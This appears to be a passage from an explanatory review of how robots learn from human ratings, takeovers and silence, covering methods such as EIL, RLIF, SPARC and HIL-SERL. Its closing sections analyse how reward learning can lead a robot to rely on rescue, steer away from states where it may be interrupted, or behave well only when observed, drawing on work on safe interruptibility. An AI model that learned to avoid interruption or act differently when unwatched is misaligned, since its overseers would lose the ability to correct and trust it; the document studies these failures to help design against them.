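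When a supervisor is reward-focused, praising good actions and ignoring bad ones, silence counts against an action. A robot that keeps practising after such an owner has left for work would gradually unlearn things it had been doing well. The chat program Cobot had a milder version of this problem. In the imitation of Cobot that Loftin and colleagues built for comparison, each silence counts as a reward of zero, so the value of a well-liked action drifts back towards zero once people stop rating it.

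These odds concern an action the robot has already taken. Some systems instead announce an action and go ahead unless the person objects. If such a system misreads silence, it can do harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

### Learning after the feedback stops

Interpreting silence correctly does not help much if the silence is permanent. The robot then has to rely on environmental reward, if its task provides any.

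In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated supervisors who rate late, skip ratings and eventually leave. In their tests with delay, 30% of ratings were on time, 60% came one action late and 10% two actions late. They also varied how often the supervisor responded, and in some runs the ratings stopped for good after 30 attempts. The robot learned to find its way through an 8-by-8 maze or to collect and deliver a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid.

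Their method, DQN-TAMER, trains two neural networks separately. One network, Q, estimates future environmental reward, as the table in Q-learning does. The other, H, predicts how a person would rate each action, as a TAMER agent does. The robot picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

where the two weights α set how much each network counts. Both start at 1. The weight on human feedback then shrinks by 0.01% with every action, so it halves about every 6,900 actions and eventually becomes negligible. The robot leans on the person early, when it knows little, and on the task's own score later.

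When the ratings stopped after 30 attempts, the robot that relied on feedback alone stagnated, while the DQN-TAMER robot kept improving and beat the other methods in both tasks. Arakawa and colleagues infer that the first robot got stuck because it had no other source of learning, which makes sense, since without new ratings its network can only train on old ones. In the maze, a flaw in the simulated supervisor may also have contributed. It rates a move "good" whenever the robot gets closer to the goal, measured in squares as if there were no walls. If the way round a wall leads away from the goal, this supervisor will discourage it, and only a robot with another source of information can learn that the feedback was wrong.

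Delayed ratings caused a different problem. Adding ratings directly to the reward helped when they were on time, but when they were late, the robot did about as well as one with no ratings. DQN-TAMER credits each rating to several recent actions, and it still worked when the researchers' assumption about the delays (equal chances of zero, one or two actions) did not match the real pattern.

All of these comparisons come from simulation, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers also had a small robot car learn a physical maze from one person's facial expressions, using software that misread about 15% of them. They report that the car learned well, but one demonstration can't show how the method would perform with a person who gets bored.

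The weight given to the supervisor's ratings also shrinks on a fixed schedule, whether or not she is watching. If she goes out for an hour and the robot keeps practising, her ratings will count for less when she comes back, even though her judgement is as good as before.

### Correcting careless ratings

A supervisor who presses "good" without looking can do more harm than one who leaves. In policy shaping, C is the assumed probability that a piece of feedback is correct. With C at 0.9, three careless "goods" raise the estimated probability that an action is optimal from 0.5 to 0.999, while three silences leave it at 0.5. The formula accounts for a steady rate of mistakes only if the designer has set C correctly, and the correct value falls when the supervisor stops paying attention.

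Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, proposed a remedy in 2020 called REPaIR, which checks the ratings against the results. It works as follows:

1. During each attempt at the task, the robot logs every state, action and rating.
2. At the end it adds up the attempt's total reward. For each rated action in the log, it keeps the highest total from any attempt in which that action received that rating.
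3. It places this best total on a scale from 0 (the lowest best total on record for any action) to 1 (the highest). That number is its trust in a "good" for the action. Its trust in a "bad" is 1 minus that number.
4. If the trust reaches an upper threshold, the robot keeps the rating. If the trust is at or below a lower threshold, it reverses the rating, and in between it throws the rating away.

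Suppose the best totals in the cup-pushing task run from −130 to 90. A push that has only ever led to a fall has a best total of −130, which is 0 on the scale. A careless "good" for it gets a trust of 0, and the robot turns it into a "bad". A push on the best route is at 1, so the robot turns a mistaken "bad" for it into a "good". A push whose best attempt ended at −20 is at 0.5, and the robot's response depends on the thresholds. It keeps either rating with the thresholds the researchers chose for policy shaping (0.05 and 0.35), but discards either one with the thresholds for one of the TAMER methods they tested (0.05 and 0.85).

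The researchers tested REPaIR on a simulated task of sorting objects into two bins. They varied the share of states with correct ratings from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with environmental reward, and also ran each method without REPaIR at ten settings of how much it relied on the teacher's feedback. They report that REPaIR matched or improved performance at all six levels of feedback quality for policy shaping and at five of the six for each TAMER method.

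A level counts towards those totals if REPaIR did at least as well as the plain method did with most of its ten settings. This makes the results look better than they are. For one TAMER method, with ratings correct in 60% or 80% of states, REPaIR was not significantly better than any of the ten settings and was significantly worse than four, yet this counted as a match. REPaIR's clearest gains came when ratings were wrong in most states. But the people in Loftin and colleagues' studies were wrong in only about 3 to 9% of their ratings, and with ratings near that accuracy, REPaIR often made the TAMER methods worse. With perfect ratings, it was significantly worse than half the settings for one TAMER method and 60% for the other. It did better with policy shaping, where, also with perfect ratings, it beat 60% of the settings and lost to 30%.

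Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tested REPaIR on a robot arm learning to grasp a cup. A camera system supplied the ratings, but it sometimes lost sight of the cup when the gripper blocked its view. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs of each version, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44). No person gave ratings in either experiment.

REPaIR judges the supervisor solely by the environmental reward, so it can work only if that reward is correct. It can't be used for tasks without a reward, and it has trouble when the supervisor knows something the reward leaves out. The owner who dislikes plates stacked on bowls says "bad" to an action that breaks nothing and finishes the job quickly. Because the action belongs to one of the robot's best attempts, the robot gives the "bad" low trust and may turn it into a "good", discarding information that only the owner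 could supply.

The fit with distraction is also imperfect. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues start from the observation that errors often depend on the state and action, as when a teacher doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits and keeps recommending positions it can't reach. But distraction depends on time. An owner who rates cup pushes reliably for ten minutes and then takes a phone call will misjudge pushes in the eleventh minute that she judged correctly in the tenth.

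REPaIR can still catch some of these errors, because it compares a rating with the robot's results whatever caused the mistake. But it doesn't record when each rating came in, so it can't learn to lower its trust in all ratings from the eleventh minute. It is also weakest on actions the robot has hardly tried, because it has few results to compare, and a careless "good" could do the most damage on those actions. The method doesn't cover silence, since it defines trust only for "good" and "bad".

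### Filtering ratings without a score

If the robot has no environmental reward, it has to find the bad ratings by comparing them with other ratings. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) starts with a small set of ratings known to be correct, about 25 to 40 in tests on one task, and uses them to train a classifier that predicts the rating an action should get. The robot compares each new rating with the classifier's prediction. It keeps the ratings that agree best, reverses some of those that disagree most, and learns from both groups. The classifier also keeps learning from these filtered ratings so that it can adapt as the robot reaches new situations.

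The tests used three simulated tasks and a scripted teacher. When 30% of the ratings were wrong, the method learned well and beat versions of the same learner without the filter. When the classifier kept updating during training, about 95% of the ratings that passed the filter in one task were correct. The paper's claim of success with up to 40% wrong ratings is generous, because at that level performance in the pole-balancing task was unstable and the average score in the Lunar Lander task fell short of the mark for a successful landing. If the starting set contained errors, the method handled 10 or 20% wrong ratings but got worse at 30%.

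Li and colleagues list distraction among the reasons why ratings go wrong. However, their simulated teacher makes each mistake independently, is equally likely to get a "good" or a "bad" wrong, and has a fixed error rate that the robot knows in advance. Independent mistakes are the easiest to remove because they cancel out. In one test, a learner with no filter learned slowly even when 40% of the ratings were wrong, as long as it could have as many ratings as it wanted.

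When an owner on the phone presses "good" after everything the robot does, the mistakes don't cancel out. If the robot is practising with plates during the call, every rating for plates is "good", deserved or not. The classifier has few other ratings for plates, so it would probably learn to predict "good" for them. The false ratings would then match its predictions, and the filter would accept them as clean. Li and colleagues left other patterns of error, and a study with real people, to future work.

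More recent work has begun to question the assumption that errors are independent, mostly in methods where a person compares two attempts and picks the better one, but the assumption is still common. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, simulates a mistaken teacher by reversing each choice with a fixed probability of 10 or 15%, and calls this qualitatively different from a teacher who is unsure only about close comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds noise that imitates a person choosing the rating next to the one they meant, and warns that this may underestimate real human error, which includes misclicks.

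*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and simulates teachers whose mistakes depend on what they see, such as how similar the two attempts are. It tests a leading filter, designed for uniform errors, on these teachers' feedback. It leaves to later work the design of filters for such mistakes and the study of how often ordinary people make them. *CleanRM* (2026) tackles a similar problem in training language models. People disagree more about an answer that trades helpfulness against empathy than about one that ignores a clear instruction, so the error rate varies from one answer to the next. Like the work of Li and colleagues, *CleanRM* relies on a small set of clean ratings.

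These improve on a coin flip, but they describe errors caused by difficult judgements. A distracted supervisor also gets easy judgements wrong, several in a row. The time of each rating would help identify these stretches, and a robot can easily record it.

Some developers replace the person's rating with a program's. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trains software to operate a computer, using an automated judge that decides from the screen whether the task is complete. The method treats the judge's verdicts as rewards that are sometimes wrong. Boredom and absence don't affect such a judge, and its mistakes should depend mainly on what is on the screen, which suits the filters better. A household robot could use one for plain facts, such as whether the plates are in the cupboard, but somebody would still have to teach the judge how the owner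 likes them stacked.

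## What happens when a supervisor misses the moment to step in?

When a supervisor misses the moment to take over, the robot goes ahead with the action, whereas a missed rating does no damage by itself because ratings come after the robot has acted. This matters most in human-gated learning, where the person decides when to take control from the robot and when to hand it back, and the system trains on the record of who was in control and when. Many of these systems assume that an action was acceptable if the supervisor did not object. This assumption, called implicit approval, is reasonable only if somebody was watching.

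### The labels one episode produces

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues showed how to turn such a record into training data. Their one-tenth-scale model car had to drive round a rectangular track without hitting anything. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, projecting each one 15 steps (about three metres) ahead. A person watched with the controls within reach and took over when a collision looked likely or the steering became jerky.

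Suppose the car drives well for 25 steps and starts drifting towards a wall at step 26. The supervisor takes over at step 41, steers it back for ten steps and lets go. The step numbers are invented, but the labels follow the researchers' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL):

| Steps | Who is driving | Label | What the car should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | The car | Good enough | These actions are acceptable |
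| 26–40 | The car | Bad | Avoid these actions |
| 41–50 | The person | Intervention | In these situations, do what the person did |
| 51 onwards | The car | Good enough, unless another takeover follows | These actions are acceptable |

EIL marks the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad because the car typically gets into trouble after following a plan for about that long. Human reaction time also delays the takeover, but Spencer and colleagues judged this delay to be much shorter than 15 steps.

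They then give each action in each situation a cost, Q(s, a). Unlike in Q-learning, a lower number is better, and the car always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each label becomes a constraint on these costs:

- Good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B
- Bad: Q(s, a) > B
- Intervention, where the person chose a: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

B is a fixed threshold, set at 0. In training, they look for costs that violate as few constraints as possible, and a weight λ sets how much copying the person counts relative to the other two constraints. Minimising the number of violations directly is hard, so in practice they use penalties that grow with the size of the violation, such as max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for a good-enough action. After each batch of driving, they add the new labels to the old ones and train again.

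At least one of the policies produced during training will provably satisfy the constraints, in the situations its own actions lead to, nearly as well as the best single policy could have satisfied them over all the data. This holds even if the supervisor only has a stop button and never demonstrates a recovery. But the guarantee only covers agreement with the labels, so if lapses have made the labels wrong, the car can satisfy them almost perfectly and still drive into the wall.

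### What a lapse does to the labels

EIL assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the car leaves the region they consider good enough, so it doesn't account for lapses.

If the supervisor is reading a message and takes over at step 51 instead of step 41, EIL marks steps 36 to 50 as bad and everything before them as good enough, including the first ten steps of the drift (26 to 35). If she misses the drift altogether and no sensor reports the collision, the whole run counts as good enough, including the crash.

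When a supervisor misses a takeover, the car hits the wall, and EIL labels the driving that led to the crash as acceptable. The wrong label can do harm for longer than the crash, because EIL keeps reusing its old labels.

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *From Evaluating to Teaching*, point out that bad training data and wrong behaviour towards a child need separate remedies. In their study, a teacher supervised a robot that was learning to tutor children. She reported making a few mistakes, and she had a button for removing bad examples from the robot's data. The researchers had assumed that the teacher would always be right, so they had not planned any way for the robot to make up for behaving wrongly towards a child. They suggest that future robots should be able to apologise. A supervisor who was out of the room also couldn't use the button to correct a mistake, because she wouldn't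 know that it had happened.

A small share of wrong labels can do a lot of damage if they are concentrated in one place. Suppose a robot that has nearly finished training heads for failure in one attempt out of 100, always at the same corner. Its supervisor watches half the time and catches 95% of failures when watching, so she misses 52.5% of them. Because failures are rare, treating every attempt she leaves alone as sound is still right about 99.5% of the time. But at the corner itself, more than half the failed attempts are labelled good enough. If training simply minimises the number of violated constraints, and nothing the robot has learned elsewhere bears on that corner, it learns that the failing action is acceptable because more labels approve the action than reject it.

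Extra practice reinforces whichever response the robot has been taught in most cases, so it helps only if the supervisor catches more than half of the failures. It would strengthen the correct response if the supervisor caught 60% of them, but the wrong one if the supervisor caught 40%.

Spencer and colleagues tested a passive supervisor in simulation. Their simulated expert assigned a penalty to each of the car's actions and took over when the penalty passed a limit, which the researchers varied. With a high limit, the expert hardly ever stepped in and the car failed to learn. With a very low limit, the expert took over so often that the car saw too few varied situations and needed more of the expert's time. An intermediate limit worked best. However, the simulated expert tolerated the same mistakes every time, whereas a distracted person catches a mistake on one lap and misses it on the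 next. The researchers left inconsistent supervisors to future work.

### How late are people who are paying attention?

Some lateness occurs even without distraction. In the study by Wang and colleagues, in which people steered a robot arm towards the right hole, participants had nothing else to do. When the arm took an efficient or legible path, they stepped in about 13.5 to 14.8 seconds after it set off, on average, with only 4 to 16% of its planned path left to travel. (The suspected mix-up of labels in that study affects which robot these figures belong to, but not their range.)

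A mistake in this task did no damage, so participants could wait and see. They might have stepped in sooner if the arm had been carrying a glass. Even so, a system that treated the whole path before each correction as approved would have learned mostly from movements towards the wrong place. Wang and colleagues advise designers to have the robot learn mainly from the correction and give less weight to the path before it, particularly when the robot is still poor at the task.

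They also argue that a missed correction is worse for learning than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary correction still shows the robot a valid way of doing the task, but when a supervisor misses a needed one, the robot may treat its failure as a success. If that is right, designers should make stepping in as easy as possible and accept some needless takeovers. This argument holds only if the needless corrections are good ones, and in the *Q-OIL* experiment many corrections were no better than the robot's own action.

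*Q-OIL* evaluates the corrections people made, so its figures exclude the ones they missed. Wang and colleagues count missed corrections, but the people in their study had no competing task. Neither study shows how often a supervisor who is also cooking dinner would step in too late. The recent research on correction timing has a related gap, because the timing of an intervention gives no information when the supervisor never intervened.

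### Learning less from silence

One way to protect the training data is to ignore everything the robot does by itself. HG-DAgger, a human-gated method from 2019, trains only on what the person does during takeovers. If the supervisor misses the moment to step in, the robot has one less example to learn from, but its mistake isn't added to the data as correct behavior.

The drawback is that takeovers mostly show how to get out of trouble. Spencer and colleagues prove that a robot can imitate recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at staying out of situations that require them. They compared the two methods on the real car, with one person supervising, at a sharp right turn:

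| | EIL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of human driving before the car stopped colliding | 311 | 223 |
| Total steps of driving before the car stopped colliding | 1,120 | 560 |
| Jerkiness of the final policy (the human driver scored 0.0114) | 0.0135 | 0.0217 |

EIL took twice as long as HG-DAgger to reach collision-free driving on this turn, but its final policy was much smoother. HG-DAgger's car weaved because its training data consisted largely of sharp swerves away from walls. In simulation, EIL needed less data than HG-DAgger on both the turn and a straight hallway. So implicit approval teaches the robot something useful, at least when researchers have told a skilled supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible. Implicit approval becomes unreliable when the supervisor's attention lapses.

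Two other methods fall in between. Sirius, which Huihan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a robot to imitate a mixture of its own past behaviour and the person's. It gives extra weight to takeovers and very little to the moments just before them, on the assumption that those moments led to the trouble. The robot's other actions stay in the mixture, so when a supervisor misses a mistake, the robot learns to imitate it.

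RLIF, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward of −1 when the person steps in and 0 otherwise, so it learns to avoid whatever leads to takeovers. RLIF doesn't assume that the person's own actions are worth copying, which helps if many corrections are poor. It also doesn't have to label a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad, because Q-learning spreads the penalty back to earlier actions, as it does with a reward for reaching a goal.

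The later a takeover comes, the less it lowers the value of the mistaken action. With a discount factor of 0.9, a takeover lowers that value by about 0.21 if it comes 15 steps after the mistake and by about 0.07 if it comes 25 steps after. If the supervisor catches the mistake only half the time, the average reduction at 15 steps falls to about 0.10. The robot may still learn to avoid the mistake, because it will prefer an action that never causes a takeover, which has a value of 0. Unlike a majority vote, this preference doesn't reverse when the supervisor misses more than half the mistakes.

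It can go wrong when people interrupt safe actions. Suppose a robot can carry a plate quickly, which is safe but alarms its owner, or slowly along the very edge of the counter, which is dangerous but looks calm. If the owner interrupts the fast route 60% of the time and the edge route 50% of the time, the robot will choose the edge. RLIF's penalty is for takeovers, and a takeover depends on what somebody noticed. (Whether such a robot would learn to behave differently when nobody is there is a separate problem.)

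| Method | Actions nobody interrupted | Actions just before a takeover | After a missed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignores them | Ignores them | The robot loses an example |
| EIL | Labels them good enough | Labels them bad | The robot learns that the mistake is acceptable |
| Sirius | Imitates them | Gives them very little weight | The robot imitates the mistake |
| RLIF | Gives no penalty | Passes back part of the takeover penalty | The mistake looks free |

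A record of when the supervisor was watching would help all of these methods except HG-DAgger. If the record showed that the supervisor had left the room at step 20, the system could leave the later steps unlabelled.

### Proposals that go ahead unless someone objects

A supervisor who sees each action before the robot carries it out doesn't have to guess what it will do next. But if she doesn't object in time, the robot goes ahead as if she had approved.

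In SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the robot proposes an action, waits, and carries it out unless the supervisor chooses another. *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a rebuilt version of Sophie's cake-baking task. The robot looked at the object it meant to use and waited two seconds. If the person did nothing, the robot carried out the proposed action and gave it a reward of 0.25. If the person clicked on something else, the robot did that instead, giving the new action a reward of 0.5 and its original proposal no reward.

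Forty people, most of whom knew little about robots or machine learning, taught the robot in three sessions with SPARC and three with a method based on ratings and hints. SPARC did better on nearly everything the researchers measured. In the first session with the first system each person used, the median teaching time was 9.0 minutes with SPARC and 16.3 minutes with the alternative. By their last session with SPARC, more than half the participants taught the whole task without a failure. Participants also found SPARC less demanding, and 38 of the 40 preferred it.

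The alternative did unusually badly. Only 12.5% of participants managed to teach the task with it, compared with 12 of 13 in the original research by Thomaz and Breazeal. Senft and colleagues put this down to their participants' lack of technical knowledge. They also had to rebuild the method without its full details, and they simplified the learning rule so that rewards didn't spread back to earlier steps. This simplification probably hurt the alternative, which relies on occasional ratings, more than SPARC, which rewards every action. The experiment shows that beginners can teach with SPARC, but it probably overstates SPARC's advantage.

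Implicit approval worked well in this study because participants were watching. Before the final test, 37.5% of them checked that the robot was ready by letting it bake the whole cake without any commands, so their silence during that run did mean approval.

If nobody is watching, the same rule rewards whatever the robot does. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that when a teacher fails to stop an action because of inattention or a late response, the robot will reinforce it and the teacher will have to correct it later. They add that the robot can get stuck in loops, such as moving left and then right, until someone intervenes.

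The published learning rule suggests that a robot could learn bad actions if its supervisor is absent. The robot always proposes the action with the highest value. If every value starts at zero and nobody is supervising, the first action the robot happens to try in a given situation earns 0.25, which puts its value above the others, so the robot keeps proposing it. The reward in the published algorithm depends only on whether someone objected, so putting the spoon in the oven, which ends the attempt in failure, would also earn 0.25.

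How much work would the supervisor have to do on her return? The robot updates its values as in Q-learning, except that "max" is the highest value in the same situation, not the next one. Taking α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 from the cup-pushing experiments, and assuming that she always chooses the same replacement, the sums come out as follows:

| Times the robot repeated the wrong action unopposed | Value of that action | Corrections needed before the robot proposes the right one |
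|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 17 |

The value of the wrong action can never exceed 2.5, so even after a long absence the supervisor would never need more than 23 corrections in any one situation. This limit comes largely from making the reward for a correction twice that for silence. But she has to be there and react within two seconds each time. The limit also applies to each situation separately, and the simulated kitchen has more than 10,000 of them.

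Two years later, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested SPARC in two primary schools, in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*. Children aged 8 to 10 played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen while a small humanoid robot encouraged them and gave hints. The robot had 655 possible actions. A psychology PhD student supervised it through a tablet while it learned from sessions with 25 children. When the robot proposed an action, she had a short time to cancel it before the robot carried it out. Another 25 children played with a robot that gave no help during the game, and 25 more played with a robot that used the trained policy unsupervised.

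For the unsupervised robot, the researchers replaced the teacher with a program that accepted every proposal after a short delay. This had the same effect as a supervisor who never responded. Children who played with this robot discovered about as many correct links between animals and their food as those with the supervised robot, and both groups found more than the children whose robot gave no help.

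This doesn't show that the supervisor's absence would have been harmless during training. By then she had spent 25 sessions filtering out bad proposals. The children's test scores are also a weak check on the robot's behaviour, because they improved by about the same amount in all three groups, including the one that got no help. The researchers also note that they did not compare the trained robot with one that chose its actions at random.

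The robot also made so many proposals that the teacher didn't always have time to judge them. In her diary for the third session, she wrote that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". Ten sessions later she noticed that she had been automatically skipping good ones. In the published log of the first minute with one child, near the end of training, the robot made eight proposals and she confirmed two. Each refusal gave the proposed action a negative reward, so she was teaching the robot that some good actions were bad.

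The researchers had expected the teacher to intervene less as the robot improved, but she accepted and refused roughly the same number of proposals throughout the 25 children's sessions, though she said the work felt easier. Because the study had only one teacher, we can't know whether others would have learned to trust the robot sooner or started accepting every proposal.

### Measuring success separately

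A robot doesn't have to treat a supervisor's silence as approval if it has another way to tell whether it succeeded. HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues released in 2024 and later published in *Science Robotics*, provides one. Training begins with human demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator corrects it by remote control, and a separate program, trained on camera images, decides whether each attempt has succeeded and supplies the reward.

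The tasks included fitting a memory module into a computer's motherboard, assembling a timing belt, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times faster.

The system stores the operator's actions both with the demonstrations and with the robot's general experience. The robot's own actions go only into the general experience, where the success signal determines their value. If the operator misses a mistake and the attempt fails, the robot receives no reward. The mistake may still bend a connector, but the system doesn't record it as acceptable.

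This protection depends on the success detector. A camera that detects when the memory module is in its slot may not detect that the robot scratched the board on the way. The operator's attention is still the only safeguard against harm that the detector doesn't cover.

Corrections become rarer as the robot improves, but someone has to be ready to make them throughout. Training for an hour or two is very short for a robot, but it exceeds the half hour or so that Bainbridge estimated a person can watch effectively for rare events. The final success rates show that skilled people can supervise well enough, for long enough, to produce excellent policies in a laboratory. They describe the robot after training, so they don't measure how many mistakes the operator caught late or missed. They also don't show how well the method would work if the operator left for ten minutes.

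### Failures the robot never experiences

An attentive supervisor stops failures before they happen, so the robot's training data includes failures only from the moments when the supervisor's attention lapses. Statisticians would call this data censored, because the supervisor's interventions hide some of the outcomes.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and would fail 100 of them without help. If a supervisor catches 95 of those, five still fail. A robot that learned only from outcomes would estimate its failure rate at 0.5%, although its rate without help is 10%.

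The robot learns different things from the other 95 attempts depending on how the system records a rescue. In the cup-pushing task, a fall lowers the entry for that push from 0 to −12.5. If the supervisor blocks the push and the system stores only what she did instead, the entry stays at 0 and the push still looks untested. If the system credits the push with whatever happened next, the entry can rise, which is worse. For example, if she catches the cup and puts it on a square where the best estimate is 40, the entry for the dangerous push rises to 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 40) = 3.5.

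HIL-SERL advises operators to avoid long takeovers that carry the robot all the way to success, because early in training these make the robot overestimate how well things are going. Short corrections that leave the robot to finish or fail by itself give it more accurate experience.

Treating the takeover as a warning removes much of the problem. EIL marks the steps before it as bad, and RLIF penalises them, so in the example above the robot would receive a signal about all 95 prevented failures. But a takeover is only the supervisor's prediction that something was about to go wrong, and stepping in prevents anyone from finding out whether she was right. Wang and colleagues could count unnecessary corrections only because they had programmed the arm's path and knew where it would have ended up. A learning robot has no preprogrammed path to check against. If its owner always grabs the plate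 when the robot moves fast, nobody will find out whether the robot could have moved fast safely.

So occasional failures can be valuable, and a supervisor's lapse sometimes allows one. For the robot to learn from it, something other than the supervisor has to register the failure, such as a sensor that detects the cup on the floor. Otherwise, a system that treats the supervisor's silence as approval will learn that the failed action was correct. The failure also has to do little damage and leave the robot able to carry on. A dropped sponge meets these conditions, but a dropped glass does too much damage. The approach is unacceptable where a failure could mean hitting a child.

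Even when failures do little harm, lapses are a poor way to collect them because they give an uneven sample of the robot's mistakes. If supervisors relax when the robot seems competent, most of the failures will come from tasks it appears to do well, and few from the ones that worry people. A supervisor who deliberately holds back, as the operators in the 2025 work on suboptimal interventions did, can do better, because the robot experiences failure while somebody is watching.

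Some robots may be able to learn a task without ever failing at it. In the 2017 SPARC experiment, one of the researchers taught the cake task five times, following the best possible strategy. The robot never failed during training and succeeded in all five tests. But the simulated kitchen always responded in the same way, so the robot could repeat the path it had learned and never face a situation where it might go wrong. In a real kitchen, a wet plate or a half-open drawer will put the robot in situations that its teacher kept it out of during training.

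## Can a robot learn to act differently when nobody is watching?

A robot that gets credit for what happens after a rescue can learn to rely on rescue, taking risks that succeed only because somebody is there to catch its mistakes. A different problem is that a robot may behave well only when observed, because it isn't penalised for bad behaviour at other times. Ordinary reward learning can produce both problems, even if the robot doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

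### Relying on rescue

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along a counter by two routes. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.) The safe route always earns 5. The short route runs towards an edge, where the robot carries straight on unless its supervisor catches it. If she does, the cup arrives early and the robot earns 10. If she doesn't, the cup breaks and the robot earns −100. If p is the probability that she catches it, and the robot credits the result to the route it chose, the average value of the short route is

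10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

This exceeds 5 once p is above 105/110, or about 0.955.

| Chance of a catch | Value of the short route | Better route | Broken cups per 100 short trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.9 | Short | 1 |
| 90% | −1 | Safe | 10 |
| 50% | −45 | Safe | 50 |

A supervisor who catches 99% of the mistakes during training therefore teaches the robot to take the short route along the edge. If she later catches only 90%, each trip is worth −1 on average, while the safe route would have earned 5. Her attention is likely to slip at about that point, because people check a system less once it has worked for a while. More careful supervision in training would not have helped, since a perfect supervisor makes the short route look even better.

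A robot that is still learning would react quickly to a broken cup. With the step size of 0.1 from the cup-pushing experiments, one accident lowers its estimate for the short route from 8.9 to about −2, and it switches to the safe route. But nine rescues in a row when it later explores the short route would raise that estimate above the safe route's again. If the developers froze the policy before delivery, the robot would keep breaking cups.

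One remedy is to penalize the robot for each rescue. In this example, any penalty above 5 makes the safe route better no matter how attentive the supervisor is. RLIF penalizes takeovers this way, although a designer would rarely know how large the penalty has to be. Another remedy is to change what the robot learns from an intervention.

### Learning as if interruptions will stop

Interventions can also make a good action look bad to a robot. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

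Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. When the operator presses a button, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as backing away from an edge, and learns from the actions it actually carried out. At each step it acts as follows:

- with probability θ × I(s), it follows the interruption policy;
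- otherwise, it follows its own policy, π.

I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly state s calls for an interruption, and θ is an upper limit on the probability of interruption. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 on some schedule that still lets π become as good as the best possible uninterrupted policy. Both policies start from the situations that the interrupted robot reached. This means the robot should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

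Q-learning meets this definition, but a closely related method called Sarsa does not. To value the state that follows an action, Q-learning uses max Q(s′, a′), while Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for the next action a′ that the robot actually takes.

If the operator imposes the next action, Sarsa includes it in the estimate, so the values it learns reflect the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that this can change the robot's behavior. One course of action earns 1 per step but passes through a state where the operator may override the robot and cut the reward to 0. A second earns 0.9 per step and avoids that state. With γ at 0.5, they are worth 2 and 1.8 without interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the second. Drawing a′ from the robot's own policy, instead of using the action the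 operator imposed, is a small change that makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

In the kitchen counter example, if the supervisor rescues the cup by steering the robot away from the edge through its controls, the robot records that turning at the edge earned 10. From the few times she failed to do so, it records that going straight on earned −100. Q-learning values the edge by the better of these two actions, so the robot can learn to take the short route and make the turn itself, which is better than avoiding the edge. This doesn't work if she catches the cup by hand. The robot has no action that corresponds to her catch, so Q-learning treats the catch as part of the surroundings and attributes the reward to the short route.

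The proof for Q-learning also depends on conditions that a household robot would struggle to meet:

- The robot faces a finite number of states and can get from any of them to any other. A smashed heirloom breaks this condition.
- Rewards have upper and lower limits, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. A constant 0.1 does not qualify.
- The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, while choosing its best-rated action more and more consistently.

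The last condition requires θ to stay below 1 at every stage, even as it approaches 1. Orseau and Armstrong state explicitly that θ describes how often the robot obeys once a person has pressed the button, not how often she presses it. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to sometimes ignore the stop button, which would be unacceptable near a child. Without those exceptions, a robot whose supervisor never failed to press the button would never find out what lies beyond the edge.

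Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has given the robot a correct reward for the task. Safe interruptibility stops interruptions from distorting that reward, but it can't add a penalty that the reward leaves out.

### Which algorithms exploit an override?

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any arrangement in which the action a robot executes can differ from the one its policy chose. The paper adds P(a | π, s), the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π, to the usual description of a learning problem. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects a robot's plans before letting it start.

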